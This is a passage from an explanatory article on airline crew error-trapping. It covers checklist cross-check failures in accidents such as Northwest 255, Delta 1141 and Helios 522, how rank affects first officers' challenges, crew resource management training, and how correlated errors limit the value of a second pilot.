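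The most worrying cases were on the approach to landing. Eleven of the 60 approaches were "unstabilised" at some point, meaning the aircraft's speed, path, engine power or configuration was outside the airline's limits. Eight crews continued below the height at which their airline required them to abandon the landing, and monitoring pilots left out calls that should have prompted them to stop. Berman and Dismukes observe that pilots tend to stop monitoring when they are busiest, which is when they need it most. All eight aircraft were stable before touchdown, but one was not stable until 200 feet and landed too far along the runway. Five were stable by 500 feet, which made Dismukes and Berman wonder whether the 1,000-foot limit that two of the airlines used was entirely realistic.

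### Why other studies found that crews caught more

Dismukes and Berman compare their 18 per cent with two higher figures. Klinect and colleagues reported in 1999 that airline crews trapped 36 per cent of their errors, and Thomas and Petrilli reported in 2006 that crews in a flight simulator detected and managed 63 per cent.

The 36 per cent figure came from line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights and promise the crew confidentiality. Berman made 39 of his 60 flights as part of such an audit. *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) defines the terms behind this research. A crew "traps" an error by detecting and managing it before it has consequences, and "fails to respond" if it misses or ignores the error. These definitions are close to what Berman recorded, so different definitions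 of trapping probably don't explain much of the gap.

The main difference seems to be how much the observers recorded. Klinect and colleagues counted 1.84 errors per flight, and Berman counted 15 deviations. If crews trapped 36 per cent of the 1.84 errors, they trapped about 0.7 per flight. Berman's flights had about 2.7 corrections each, roughly four times as many, but these were a smaller share of the total because his count included many trivial deviations that nobody would bother to correct.

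The 1999 figure may be too low for honest mistakes. More than half of the errors in that audit were deliberate departures from procedure, and a crew is unlikely to correct something it has chosen to do. The simulator figure may be too high for real flights because, as Dismukes and Berman point out, a simulator cannot fully reproduce the pressures and opportunities for error of a real flight.

Larger audits give similar figures. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, describe an archive of more than 4,500 flights at 25 airlines, with about three errors per flight. Crews did not detect or did not respond to about 45 per cent of errors. About a quarter of all errors led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesirable state. Across these studies, crews probably catch between a third and two-thirds of the errors that an ordinary observer would record.

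That range is wide partly because airlines differ. Helmreich and colleagues found 0.86 errors per flight at one airline and 2.5 at another, and warned against treating such data as industry norms. Crews may also behave better when somebody is watching. Merritt and Klinect say the audits promise confidentiality because pilots would otherwise put on an "angel performance".

By 2013 the archive had grown to more than 20,000 flights. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that observers found checklist errors on 26 per cent of them, whereas Berman saw at least one checklist deviation on 68 per cent of his. Observers recorded at least one deliberate departure from procedure on 49 per cent of the archive's flights, and running a checklist from memory was among the most common kinds. Flights with no deliberate departures averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, and flights with two or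 more averaged 7.5. Deliberate departures may cause other errors, but a rushed or careless crew would also be likely to make both.

More recently, Barshi described an increase in checklist errors reported to NASA. Some crews had lined up on the runway before discovering that the flaps were not set, and others had climbed away with the cabin's air supply switched off. Pilots submit these reports voluntarily, so an increase could mean that they are making more errors or reporting more of them.

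## Accidents in which the cross-check failed

The crews in Barshi's reports discovered their mistakes in time, but the crews in five accidents between 1987 and 2014 did not. Each aircraft had at least two pilots, and a routine check should have exposed the problem. Some crews never started the checklist, some gave the right answers without looking, and some habitually skipped the check. In all five cases, another safeguard also failed.

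| Accident | What the crew missed | How the check failed | Further safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest 255, Detroit, 1987 | Flaps and slats retracted | Nobody started the taxi checklist | Takeoff warning had no power |
| Delta 1141, Dallas–Fort Worth, 1988 | Flaps and slats retracted | Right answer, given in under a second | Takeoff warning did not sound |
| Helios 522, Greece, 2005 | Cabin pressure control in manual | Three successive checks missed it | Crew misread the warning horn |
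| Spanair 5022, Madrid, 2008 | Flaps and slats retracted | Skipped at first, then confirmed without a real look | Takeoff warning did not sound |
| Gulfstream G-IV, Bedford, 2014 | Flight controls locked | Both pilots habitually skipped the control check | Throttle restriction was too weak |

### A checklist nobody started

On the evening of 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. Slats are panels on the front edge of the wing that, like flaps, add lift at low speed. The aircraft, an MD-82, barely climbed, hit a light pole half a mile beyond the runway and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. In its accident report, *Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82* (1988), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the taxi to the runway from the cockpit voice recording.

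Northwest's procedure applied both kinds of redundancy to setting the flaps. The first officer was supposed to extend them soon after the aircraft left the parking area, and did not have to tell the captain. "Flaps" was then the first item on the taxi checklist, which required both pilots to look at the indicator and call out the setting.

Until December 1986, crews had a third chance to notice retracted flaps, because the before-takeoff checklist also included the flaps. Republic Airlines, which later merged with Northwest, had added them to the taxi checklist in 1985 and kept them on both lists only while crews got used to the change. After the airline removed them from the before-takeoff checklist, with the FAA's approval, the taxi checklist was the only procedure left that could reveal retracted flaps.

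Northwest crews usually finished that checklist within a minute or two of starting to taxi. On flight 255, the first officer spent that time listening to a new recording of airport information and then checking whether the aircraft was light enough for a shorter runway than planned. The captain missed a turn, and the controller could not call the crew back at once because the first officer had not changed radio frequency. By the time they had sorted this out, the aircraft had reached a part of the airport where the crew would normally have finished the checklist, and the NTSB concluded that both pilots probably believed they had.

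The other lists before takeoff have clearer cues, such as a closing door or the edge of the runway. Pilots can reasonably run the taxi list at almost any point on the way to the runway, so there is no particular moment when they would notice they had skipped it. Nothing on the paper card showed that the pilots had missed it.

To keep crews from forgetting a whole checklist, the airline required the captain to call for each one and the first officer to ask about it if the captain did not. On this flight the captain did not call for the after-start, taxi or before-takeoff checklists. The crew ran only two of them, which the first officer started without asking. The crew was therefore relying on the first officer's memory, and when he was busy the captain did not remind him.

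Why the first officer didn't extend the flaps is less certain. Dean and Pruchnicki (2008), who compare the accident with a later incident in the magazine article *Deadly*, think he decided to wait and then forgot. The NTSB considered this possible because the change of runway might have required a different flap setting, but it could not establish that this happened. He may also have assumed that he had already extended them, as he always did at that stage.

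The pilots still had several signs in front of them. The flap indicator read zero, and two lights that should have been on were off. The controller sent the aircraft onto the runway nearly two minutes before clearing it to take off, so the pilots had time to notice. Once the aircraft was moving, the indicators were at or beyond the edge of the area pilots normally watch during takeoff. The pilots had one more clue when the system that sets engine power automatically did not engage. They had not put it in takeoff mode, which was another item on the taxi checklist. They corrected only that omission, before the aircraft reached 100 knots, and continued the takeoff.

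Outside observers also missed the error. Two other Northwest first officers watched the takeoff, one from the aircraft next in line and the other from about 150 feet to the side of the runway. Both told investigators that the flaps were extended. They may have remembered what a departing aircraft usually looks like, just as a pilot may see the setting that is usually there.

The takeoff warning should have sounded when the pilots increased power, but it had no electricity. Investigators traced the loss to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat but could not determine why it had stopped supplying current. The before-start checklist required both pilots to inspect the circuit breakers. On the recording, the first officer begins the item, the captain says "Checked" and the first officer moves on within about two seconds. A careful look might not have helped, since the breaker could have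 opened later or failed while appearing closed. Still, besides missing the flap check, the crew had hurried the check that might have revealed the fault in the warning system.

The NTSB's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (2022) estimates in its findings that the aircraft would have cleared the light pole by 500 feet even if the crew had extended only the slats, one part of the correct set-up.

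The accident also bears on the argument about listing critical items twice. Mauro and colleagues object that a second question rarely changes a pilot's mind, but the Detroit pilots were not asked about the flaps even once. The first officer ran the before-takeoff checklist and, by the NTSB's account, did three of its four items properly. If the flaps had still been on that list, he would probably have read the item aloud. He might have answered it from expectation, but the crew would have had another chance to catch the mistake.

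### The right words without a real check

Delta Air Lines flight 1141 crashed just over a year later, on 31 August 1988, after taking off from Dallas–Fort Worth with its flaps and slats retracted. Fourteen people died. The aircraft, a Boeing 727, carried a flight engineer, or second officer, as well as two pilots.

This crew did read the checklist. The second officer called "Flaps", and the first officer replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light". That is the correct answer for a properly configured 727 and covers the flap lever, the flap gauge and the light that comes on when the slats are extended. Investigators timed the gap between challenge and response at less than one second, according to the accident report quoted by Degani and Wiener.

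To check all three items, the first officer would have had to look at three places. If the eyes need about 300 milliseconds on each, as Dismukes and Berman estimate, that takes about 0.9 seconds, plus the time to move between them. It is therefore very unlikely that he made a proper check before answering. The timing does not prove that he never looked, because he could have gone on looking while he spoke.

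The response was about as specific as checklist designers ask for, but a colleague still has to compare it with the controls. Two other people in the cockpit of flight 1141 could have done so, and neither corrected the response.

In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the FAA about the accident, investigators blamed repetition. The flaps on a 727 are usually at 15 degrees for takeoff and the green light is always on, so crews can easily slip into reciting the answer. At the public hearing, the first and second officers both described instances of pilots answering the flap challenge with what they expected. The letter asked the FAA to make sure airlines' manuals state clearly which crew member must look at each item.

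The pilots had also been distracted by a 13-minute chat with a flight attendant shortly before takeoff, in breach of federal regulations, according to a report on the investigation's documents in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that the board later voted 4 to 1 to blame the captain, the first officer and the failed takeoff warning, and held that Delta and the FAA had contributed.

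Three weeks before the crash, an inspection found that the takeoff warning horn was weak and intermittent. Mechanics replaced the horn, which was easy to reach, and the system then passed its test, but one successful test could not rule out an intermittent fault. The old horn also worked properly once the repair shop had cleaned its contacts. After the accident, the NTSB found corrosion and a badly bent part in the switch that triggers the warning, and concluded that the earlier repair had probably missed an intermittent fault.

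The FAA had already responded to the Detroit accident with a bulletin telling its inspectors to review how airlines tested their takeoff warnings. It approved the bulletin in June 1988. The FAA office responsible for Delta received it on 30 August, the day before the crash, and the inspector sent it to the airline two weeks after the crash.

Helios Airways flight 522, a Boeing 737, left Cyprus for Prague on 14 August 2005. That morning an engineer had tested the cabin for air leaks, which involved switching the pressurisation control from automatic to manual. The last step in the maintenance instructions was to return the aircraft to its initial condition, but the three actions listed under that step did not include switching the control back to automatic. Investigators concluded that the control had stayed in manual. As a result, a valve that lets air out of the cabin remained partly open,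 and the cabin lost pressure as the aircraft climbed.

The crew had three chances to find the setting. The first officer's preflight flow included putting the switch in automatic. Air conditioning and pressurisation was also item 12 of 25 on the before-start checklist and the first item on the after-takeoff checklist. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the Greek accident board named the crew's failure to recognise the setting on all three occasions as a direct cause of the accident.

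A green light marked "MANUAL" was lit throughout on the panel above the pilots. It is normally off at every stage of a flight. The investigators believed the light was clearly visible, because it was daytime and the panel lights were at their bright setting. They suggested that the crew had looked at the panel without noticing the light, which is a particular risk in a preflight flow of 40 to 80 actions done from memory.

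The wording probably made this easier, since the required answer on the after-takeoff list was simply "set", for a panel with several switches.

No recording of the pilots' conversation survives from this part of the flight, so nobody knows what they said or whether they read the lists aloud. The evidence that the crew spoke the answers without checking is therefore weaker for flight 522 than for Delta 1141. There is stronger evidence that the three checks shared a weakness, as seems to have happened on the Boeing 737 where Berman saw a crew miss a wrong pressurisation setting on two checklists. On flight 522, the same people made all the checks within a short time, looking at a switch that was almost always in the right position.

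The last safeguard, a horn warning of low cabin pressure, worked, but the crew misunderstood it. The captain reported a takeoff configuration warning to the airline, although the aircraft was already climbing through 16,000 feet. The correct first response was to put on oxygen masks. According to Dismukes and Berman, the pilots apparently became preoccupied with this mistaken diagnosis and a related cooling warning until they passed out. The autopilot levelled the aircraft at about 34,000 feet, and it flew on for three hours before the engines stopped. All 121 people on board died. Having a second pilot did not protect against the wrong diagnosis, and both pilots were losing oxygen at the same time.

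On 20 August 2008, Spanair flight 5022, another MD-82, took off from Madrid with its flaps and slats retracted, and no warning sounded. The crash killed 154 people. Spanish investigators concluded that the crew had neither set nor cross-checked the flaps during the after-start checklist and had left them out of a further check while taxiing. The crew went through the final items just before takeoff, but without really checking the flap and slat indicators. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008), a presentation given to the FAA two months after the accident, groups it with the crashes in Detroit and Dallas, where the flaps were also up and the warning also failed.

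### Habits that both pilots share

On 31 May 2014, the crew of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with the gust lock on. This device holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked, so that wind cannot damage them. A pilot can detect that the lock is on by moving the controls through their full range before takeoff, which takes a few seconds, but neither pilot did so. When the aircraft was fast enough to fly, they could not raise its nose, and they were slow to abandon the takeoff. The jet ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, killing all seven people on board.

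Investigators found from recorded data that the same two pilots had not done a complete control check before 98 per cent of their previous 175 takeoffs in that aircraft. The Bedford pilots were following their usual routine, which did not include the check, whereas a series of interruptions had disturbed the Detroit crew's routine.

A second pilot gives no protection against an omission that both pilots regard as normal, because even a pilot who is willing to correct the other's mistakes will not see it as a mistake. In this case there was also a mechanical safeguard. The gust lock, when on, should have kept the throttles from moving far enough for the crew to attempt a takeoff, but the design allowed more movement than it was supposed to.

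The NTSB suspected a milder version of the same problem at Northwest. The captain showed no surprise when the first officer started checklists without being asked, and the first officer seemed to expect this. Colleagues described both as meticulous and professional. The investigators inferred that both had learned to work this way over a long time and that other pilots had accepted it, but could not say how common the practice was at the airline. The evidence for a settled habit is much stronger at Bedford, because investigators there had a record of previous takeoffs, while the Northwest investigators relied on how comfortable the two men sounded.

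Two pilots can also share a habit from another aircraft. Degani and Wiener describe the 1987 crash of an Air New Orleans commuter aircraft, a BAe J-31, whose crew had not set the engine-speed levers for takeoff. The captain had flown the type for 47 hours and the first officer for 15. Both had much more experience on the Beechcraft 99, in which pilots set those levers before taxiing. On the J-31, setting them was the last item before takeoff. Investigators thought the pilots, hurried by a controller, may have fallen back on the older routine and assumed the levers were already set.

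In an incident report that Degani and Wiener also quote, a crew calculated that their heavy aircraft would need flaps 5 for takeoff on a hot day, instead of the usual flaps 1. Both pilots acknowledged this but then set their speed markers for flaps 1. The crew also set the flaps to 1 and confirmed "flaps 1" on the checklist. One of them noticed the error halfway down the runway and moved the lever. The spoken answer matched the lever, so a colleague comparing the two would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, somebody had to compare the lever with the crew's earlier calculation.

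### Why accidents give no failure rate

Dismukes and Berman counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. Five of them happened partly because the crew forgot a task critical to the flight and the checklist that covered it did not catch the omission.

The accident count doesn't show that checklists miss one forgotten task in five, because investigators rarely have reason to study a crew that finds its flaps up and extends them. Suppose crews forgot a critical task 10,000 times in those years and their checklists caught all but five. Investigators would have five cases to study, as they would if crews had forgotten only ten times and the checklists had caught half. The count is therefore compatible with a very good checklist or a very poor one.

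The same caution applies to a larger figure, from a 1994 NTSB study cited by Dismukes and Berman. The study found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84 per cent of major airline accidents attributed to crew error over 12 years, but such lapses were also common on the ordinary flights Berman watched, all of which landed safely.

Accident files are also a poor guide to how reliable the other safeguards are. The takeoff warning was silent in three of the five accidents, but when a warning works, the crew normally stops on the runway and there is no accident to investigate. These accidents therefore do not show that such warnings usually fail.

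Degani and Wiener had another reason for not using accident statistics. They searched several databases, including an international one with 12,000 reports, but most reports described the outcome and not the kind of checklist error that had led to it. The five accidents here are unusually well documented, but the Helios investigators still had to guess at what the pilots did.

Dean and Pruchnicki describe a January 2008 flight in which the captain of a CRJ200 regional jet at a US airport called for "flaps 20" and the taxi checklist, then interrupted the first officer to sort out a mistaken taxi instruction. Neither returned to the checklist. At the runway, the first officer read the last item of another checklist and announced that the takeoff configuration was "okay". He was supposed to confirm this from a message on a screen. The message was not there, but he later said he thought he had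 seen it.

By then the crew had missed one checklist and wrongly confirmed an item on another, errors much like those of the crews in Detroit and Dallas. When the first officer advanced the thrust levers, a "config flaps" voice warning sounded, and the captain abandoned the takeoff at about 30 knots.

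## How rank affects whether an error is spoken of

The automatic warning that stopped the CRJ200 sounds no matter which pilot forgot the flaps. A first officer who sees that the captain has forgotten them must decide whether to speak up, and then find words that will make the captain act. A captain's error can therefore go uncorrected even after the first officer notices it, either because the first officer says nothing or because the captain ignores the comment.

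The NTSB looked for such failures in a 1994 study of 37 US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 that it had investigated in depth and attributed at least partly to the crew. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. At least one of these failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 19 accidents, such a failure followed the last error that the board had named as a cause, so crews often missed their last chance to prevent the accident.

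The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of the accidents. Becker and Ayton (2024) give the number as 30 of the 37 in *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*, their study of more recent cases. On ordinary flights the pilots usually take turns, so the captain flies about half the time. If captains flew exactly half of all flights and who was flying made no difference, the captain would be flying in 30 or more of 37 accidents by chance about once in 10,000 tries. If captains flew 62 per cent of the time, as they did on the flights Berman watched, this would still happen only about once in 100.

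The NTSB drew no conclusion from the imbalance alone, because captains may keep difficult flights for themselves, and those flights are more likely to end in an accident. However, the captain was flying in 13 of the 15 accidents that the board thought least affected by this bias.

First officers made 54 of the 70 monitoring and challenging failures, or 77 per cent, but they were also the monitoring pilot in about 81 per cent of the accidents. Their share of the failures is roughly what we would expect if captains and first officers had monitored equally badly.

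The NTSB recorded a failure to challenge for 28 of 51 bad decisions, such as continuing an approach that the crew should have abandoned, but for only 11 of 73 errors of procedure. A first officer can point out an obvious slip, such as not switching on the transponder that identifies the aircraft to radar, without questioning the captain's judgement. Saying that the captain should abandon the landing does question it, and the captain may take that as a challenge to his authority.

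Timing may also explain part of the difference. In 20 of the 28 cases, the captain's mistake was failing to do something. There is often no particular moment when a delay becomes an error, so the first officer can keep waiting, hoping the captain is about to act. A monitoring captain would also find it harder to speak up in this situation, so not all of the silence is due to rank.

### Failing to notice and failing to speak

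On the flights Berman observed, monitoring captains trapped 27.9 per cent of the flying pilot's deviations, and monitoring first officers trapped 12.1 per cent. Dismukes and Berman conclude that airlines should do more to encourage first officers to challenge, but they acknowledge that first officers may have noticed less. Neither Berman's notes nor the NTSB's records show whether a pilot missed an error or noticed it and said nothing.

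Captains usually have more experience, which might help them spot errors. But captains and first officers in the study made similar numbers of deviations, and flights with a first officer in their first year on the job had no more deviations than other flights. The airlines hired only experienced pilots, so the difference in skill between the ranks was probably small. However, avoiding mistakes is a slightly different skill from noticing someone else's.

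A simulator experiment that Becker and Ayton describe comes closer to separating the two explanations. Behrend and Dehais (2020) gave 62 commercial pilots an approach with a tailwind that required them, under company procedures, to abandon the landing. Only about half did. Captains were significantly more likely than first officers to call off the landing when they were monitoring, but not when they were flying. If first officers were worse at recognising the problem, we would expect them to do worse in both roles. This suggests that they were more reluctant to overrule a colleague. However, an experiment of this size could have missed a moderate difference between the pilots who were flying.

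Dismukes and Berman also summarise simulator research by Judith Orasanu, Ute Fischer and others, in which captains were again more likely to challenge first officers than the reverse. Pilots of both ranks challenged dangerous errors more often than harmless ones. First officers were less likely to speak when the error would embarrass the captain. Pilots most often explained their silence by saying that the error was too minor to need action, and next most often by saying that they had not noticed it.

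Those explanations may be partly rationalisation, since a pilot who kept quiet out of deference might prefer to say the error was trivial. But letting small errors pass can also be sensible. A first officer who mentions every late radio call can make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does it can discourage the first officer from speaking at all. However, a pilot can't always tell during the flight which errors will turn out to be small.

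### Hints and commands

On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 waited in the snow to take off from Washington. It received clearance 45 minutes after ground crews had de-iced it. Fischer's report to NASA, *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, examines what the pilots said to each other. The first officer pointed out ice and icicles, remarked that de-icing gave a false feeling of security, and suggested checking the tops of the wings again. The captain answered that they would be leaving soon.

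During the takeoff run, the first officer saw that the engine readings looked wrong and asked, "That don't seem right, does it?" The captain said it was right. The first officer disagreed, then gave way, saying "maybe it is". A frozen engine sensor was giving a false reading, and the aircraft crashed into the Potomac River.

The first officer had spoken about the danger several times, but he never said that they should stop. Fischer and Orasanu point out that when someone speaks this indirectly, the listener may hear only a remark about the weather and miss the request, or may understand the request but mistake politeness for indecision. They cite a 1988 analysis by the linguist Charlotte Linde, who found that captains were less likely to act on first officers' indirect suggestions than on direct ones.

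Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, studied how pilots phrase corrections by giving eight written incidents to 157 male pilots from three US airlines. In each incident the other pilot was flying and had made a mistake, and the participants wrote down exactly what they would say. In one, the aircraft was heading for heavy rain and probable thunderstorms 25 miles ahead. Possible responses ranged from a command ("Turn 30° right") to a hint about the radar picture ("That return at 25 miles looks mean"), with statements of what the crew ought to do in between, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now".

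Captains used commands about three times as often as first officers, who used hints about three times as often as captains. Both became more direct when the situation was dangerous. Commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of captains' requests, while first officers' more direct requests, including suggestions and statements of what the crew ought to do, rose from 24 to 47 per cent. Hints were still the first officers' most common choice. When the danger was high, they hinted more if the captain's mistake was embarrassing than if it was a minor oversight. A group of 31 women pilots showed the same difference by rank.

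The participants knew there was a problem and had time to choose their words, so the experiment shows how pilots would phrase a challenge but not how often they would make one. Fischer and Orasanu also studied only the first attempt, not what first officers would say if the captain ignored them.

In a second experiment, 63 pilots imagined that they had made the mistake themselves and rated how well each kind of remark would get them to correct it. Both ranks preferred statements of what the crew ought to do over commands, even in dangerous situations. Captains also rated hints from first officers above commands. But the instructions defined an effective remark as one that suited the problem and kept a good atmosphere in the crew, which counts against bluntness. The pilots had also just read a description of the problem, so they knew what each hint referred to, while a busy captain might not.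 Linde's finding about what captains did is therefore better evidence of whether hints work.

Pilots rated requests as more effective, and no less direct, when they came with a reason, such as "We are too far left of centerline". The reason also gives the other pilot something to check. Fischer and Orasanu warn that a captain's bare command may lead a first officer to comply without considering whether it is right, in which case the crew loses its second opinion.

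### The accidents behind crew resource management

In March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people in the deadliest accident in aviation history. The captain of the KLM aircraft, one of the airline's senior instructors, had started his takeoff while a Pan American aircraft was still on the runway. About a minute earlier, his first officer had stopped him from taking off before they had route clearance. As the KLM aircraft began to roll, the flight engineer heard a radio message and asked whether the Pan American aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it was, and neither colleague objected again.

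The Spanish investigators thought the captain's prestige might have made it hard for the other two crew members to imagine him making such a mistake. Becker and Ayton use the accident as an example of a steep "authority gradient", in which a difference in standing discourages junior crew members from pressing a concern. Fog also contributed by hiding the two aircraft from each other, as did overlapping radio messages that kept the KLM crew from hearing a warning clearly.

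In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines flight 173, a DC-8, circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem and prepared the cabin for an emergency. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. About 25 minutes before the crash, the flight engineer had warned that another fifteen minutes in the air would leave them very low on fuel. The NTSB blamed the captain for not monitoring the fuel or responding properly to his colleagues' remarks about it. It also found that the other two flight crew members had either not fully understood how serious the situation was or failed to communicate their concern. It recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews in decisions and teach other crew members to be assertive.

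At about the same time, NASA researchers similarly found that several jet accidents in the US had involved failures of leadership, communication and decision-making. In the early 1980s airlines began to offer training in cockpit resource management, later called crew resource management (CRM). At United, pilots attended an intensive seminar and used a questionnaire to analyse how they dealt with people. The course aimed to correct overbearing captains and timid junior pilots. By 1995, according to Becker and Ayton, international rules required CRM training for all pilots.

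### What the training teaches

CRM courses teach captains to brief the crew before takeoff and approach. The captain explains the plan, mentions what might go wrong and invites the others to speak up. This makes it easier to object, and it also tells the monitoring pilot what the captain intends to do, which makes a departure from the plan easier to recognise. Berman saw one captain skip the briefing and answer the checklist item about it with "Got any questions?" The first officer said he would like a briefing and gave one himself, and the captain then added some information. On another flight, a captain asked the first officer "Are you watching me?" before setting up the panels.

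Many courses also teach graded assertiveness, in which a pilot starts gently and becomes more explicit if nothing changes. If an approach is too fast, a first officer might begin by asking whether the captain is happy with the speed, then say that they are twenty knots fast, and then that they need to abandon the landing. If the captain still does not respond, the first officer takes control. First officers can open with the polite hint that most of them prefer, as long as they don't stop there. The Air Florida first officer instead became less assertive, going from saying that the reading was wrong to saying that it might be right.

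An airline can make challenges easier by writing the words into its procedures. On the 11 unstabilised approaches that Berman saw, no monitoring pilot said how far the aircraft was outside the limits, and the airlines did not require it. Dismukes and Berman suggest that airlines require calls such as "twenty knots fast", partly because a set phrase is easier for a first officer to say to a captain. If the procedure requires the call, a first officer who stays silent is breaking the rules.

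The last step is for the monitoring pilot to take over the aircraft by announcing "I have control", at which point the other pilot lets go. Many airlines tell the monitoring pilot to do this if the pilot flying doesn't respond to two challenges, because the pilot flying may be incapacitated. First officers seem to do this rarely. Becker and Ayton found 55 announced changes of control in the accidents and incidents they studied, and in 52 of them the captain took over from the first officer. They also report that European rules require practical training in taking control only for captains who instruct other pilots. FAA guidance issued in 2022 recommends it for pilots of every rank.

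### Whether the training works

Researchers have mostly measured whether pilots like CRM training, whether it changes their attitudes and knowledge, and whether they behave differently in a simulator or on a flight. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training and found that pilots generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour in the intended direction, but could not establish whether it had made flying safer. A 2008 meta-analysis of 16 studies by Paul O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but the effect on accidents remained just as uncertain.

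The effect of CRM training on accidents is hard to measure because accidents are rare and almost every airline now provides the training, which leaves no comparison group. Becker and Ayton note that the rate of fatal accidents fell from about 1 per million flights in 1990 to below 0.5 from 2000 onwards. CRM may have contributed, but aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control also improved during that time.

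Becker and Ayton nevertheless argue that CRM has failed to prevent poor teamwork. They judged teamwork to be a factor in 88 per cent of the 834 accidents and incidents they could assess. Like other accident counts, that figure mostly leaves out crews that caught their errors in time. They also point out that captains were flying in a growing share of the events between 2000 and 2020, when CRM should have been making it easier for first officers to challenge them. But a share can't show whether the training reduced the number of accidents. If the training had halved accidents both with the captain flying and with the first officer flying, the captain's share would have stayed the same. Their data show only that the training has not removed the imbalance.

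Dismukes and Berman fear that CRM training has become "somewhat pro forma" as airlines have cut costs. They base this on the number of planning and coordination lapses Berman saw and on how few deviations crews corrected, not on observing classes. They also think the courses teach pilots how to divide work between them but leave out the important skill of managing their own attention when they have several tasks at once.

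Supporters of CRM have usually responded to such criticism by making the training more practical. *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation* (1999) presents CRM as a set of methods for avoiding errors, trapping those that occur and limiting the harm from the rest. This emphasis on errors, rather than interpersonal style, was meant to make CRM more acceptable to pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that, after a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain to abandon an approach, the NTSB asked for role-playing or simulator exercises. First officers would practise voicing concerns, and captains would practise leading in a way that encourages them to. If O'Connor's finding that training changes behaviour is right, this kind of rehearsal seems more promising than another lecture.

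### Whether the captain should fly

Some researchers propose changing who flies instead of relying on first officers to speak up more. Becker and Ayton examined reports of 841 airline accidents and incidents from 2000 to 2020. They found that the captain was flying in 71 per cent of them, and in 80 per cent of the accidents that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair.

To test their assumption that captains fly half of all flights, they looked at collisions with birds and other wildlife, which should not depend on who is flying. The captain was flying in 14 of 30 collisions. This supports an even split overall, but 30 cases are too few to rule out a moderate imbalance, and captains might still keep the difficult flights for themselves.

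The result also depends on how Becker and Ayton classified the events. They usually counted the captain as flying if the captain took over from the first officer shortly before an accident, or if both pilots were moving the controls. When they instead counted the first officer as flying in all 107 such events, the captain's share fell to 58 per cent. That is still clearly more than half, but less than the 62 per cent of ordinary flights on which Berman saw captains flying. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although several earlier studies point in the same direction. A 2018 review by Beveridge and colleagues found that who was flying made a significant difference in 16 of 18 studies.

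Workload is another possible explanation besides rank, because a captain who is flying has less attention left for decisions. In a NASA simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were also flying. Becker and Ayton's data give only limited support to the idea that poor teamwork is to blame, since they found a link between who was flying and poor teamwork among the aircraft losses but not across all the events.

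If the first officer flew, the captain would have more time to think, and the monitoring would be done by the captain, who is more willing to challenge the other pilot. By 1992, one large European airline had adopted a version of this, with the first officer flying from the start of the descent until the crew had to decide whether to land. Some authorities instead require the captain to fly in very poor visibility or at difficult airports.

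However, captains would lose practice if they never flew, and they would still make the important decisions. A first officer who disagreed with a decision would have to say so while flying the aircraft. On Berman's flights, captains and first officers alike corrected less than 10 per cent of the monitoring pilot's deviations when they were flying. In the Portland and Air Florida accidents, the first officer was flying and the captain was free to monitor, but the captain did not act on the warnings he heard.

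Becker and Ayton's more ambitious proposal is to train both pilots as captains and have them alternate command as well as flying, so that the pilot who is monitoring is always in command. This would reduce the difference in status and let both pilots keep up their flying skills, but airlines would need many more pilots with a captain's training. Nobody has yet shown that it would reduce accidents.

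### National culture

Some researchers think deference to captains depends on where the pilots come from. Surveys by Merritt and Helmreich found that pilots from English-speaking countries tended to prefer captains who consult their crews, and that even the junior ones expected to contribute to decisions in an emergency. Pilots from other countries were more likely to want a captain who takes charge and gives orders. *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation* lists the difficulty of transferring CRM between cultures as one of CRM's limitations.

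To test whether these attitudes predict what pilots would say, Fischer and Orasanu gave their written incidents to 376 pilots from three European countries. They expected a wider gap between the ranks than among American pilots, because the surveys had found European crews more hierarchical, but the gap was narrower. European captains hinted more than American captains, and European first officers gave more commands than American first officers. Fischer and Orasanu suggest that a pilot's agreement with a general statement about questioning captains may be a poor predictor of the words that pilot would use in a particular situation.

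The three European groups also differed from one another in ways that a single "European" category would have hidden. In dangerous situations, first officers in one group switched mainly to commands, those in another hardly changed, and those in the third responded much like the Americans.

Becker and Ayton found that the captain was flying in most accidents and incidents in every region they examined, from 66 per cent for North American airlines to 83 per cent for South American and Caribbean ones. The differences might reflect how willing first officers are to speak, but they might equally reflect how often captains in each region choose to fly. The South American and Caribbean figure is also based on only 42 events. National culture may affect how steep the authority gradient is, but the crews at Portland and Washington were both from the United States, where junior pilots say they expect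 to take part in decisions.

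## How much a second checker adds when errors are correlated

First officers can challenge a captain only about errors they have noticed, so their willingness to speak up doesn't help when both pilots miss the same wrong setting. The protection a second pilot adds therefore depends on how often each pilot misses an error and how often both miss the same one.

As with the flow and the checklist earlier, two checks that each fail 1 time in 100 will both fail 1 time in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. If the failures are correlated, the rate at which both fail can be anything up to 1 in 100.

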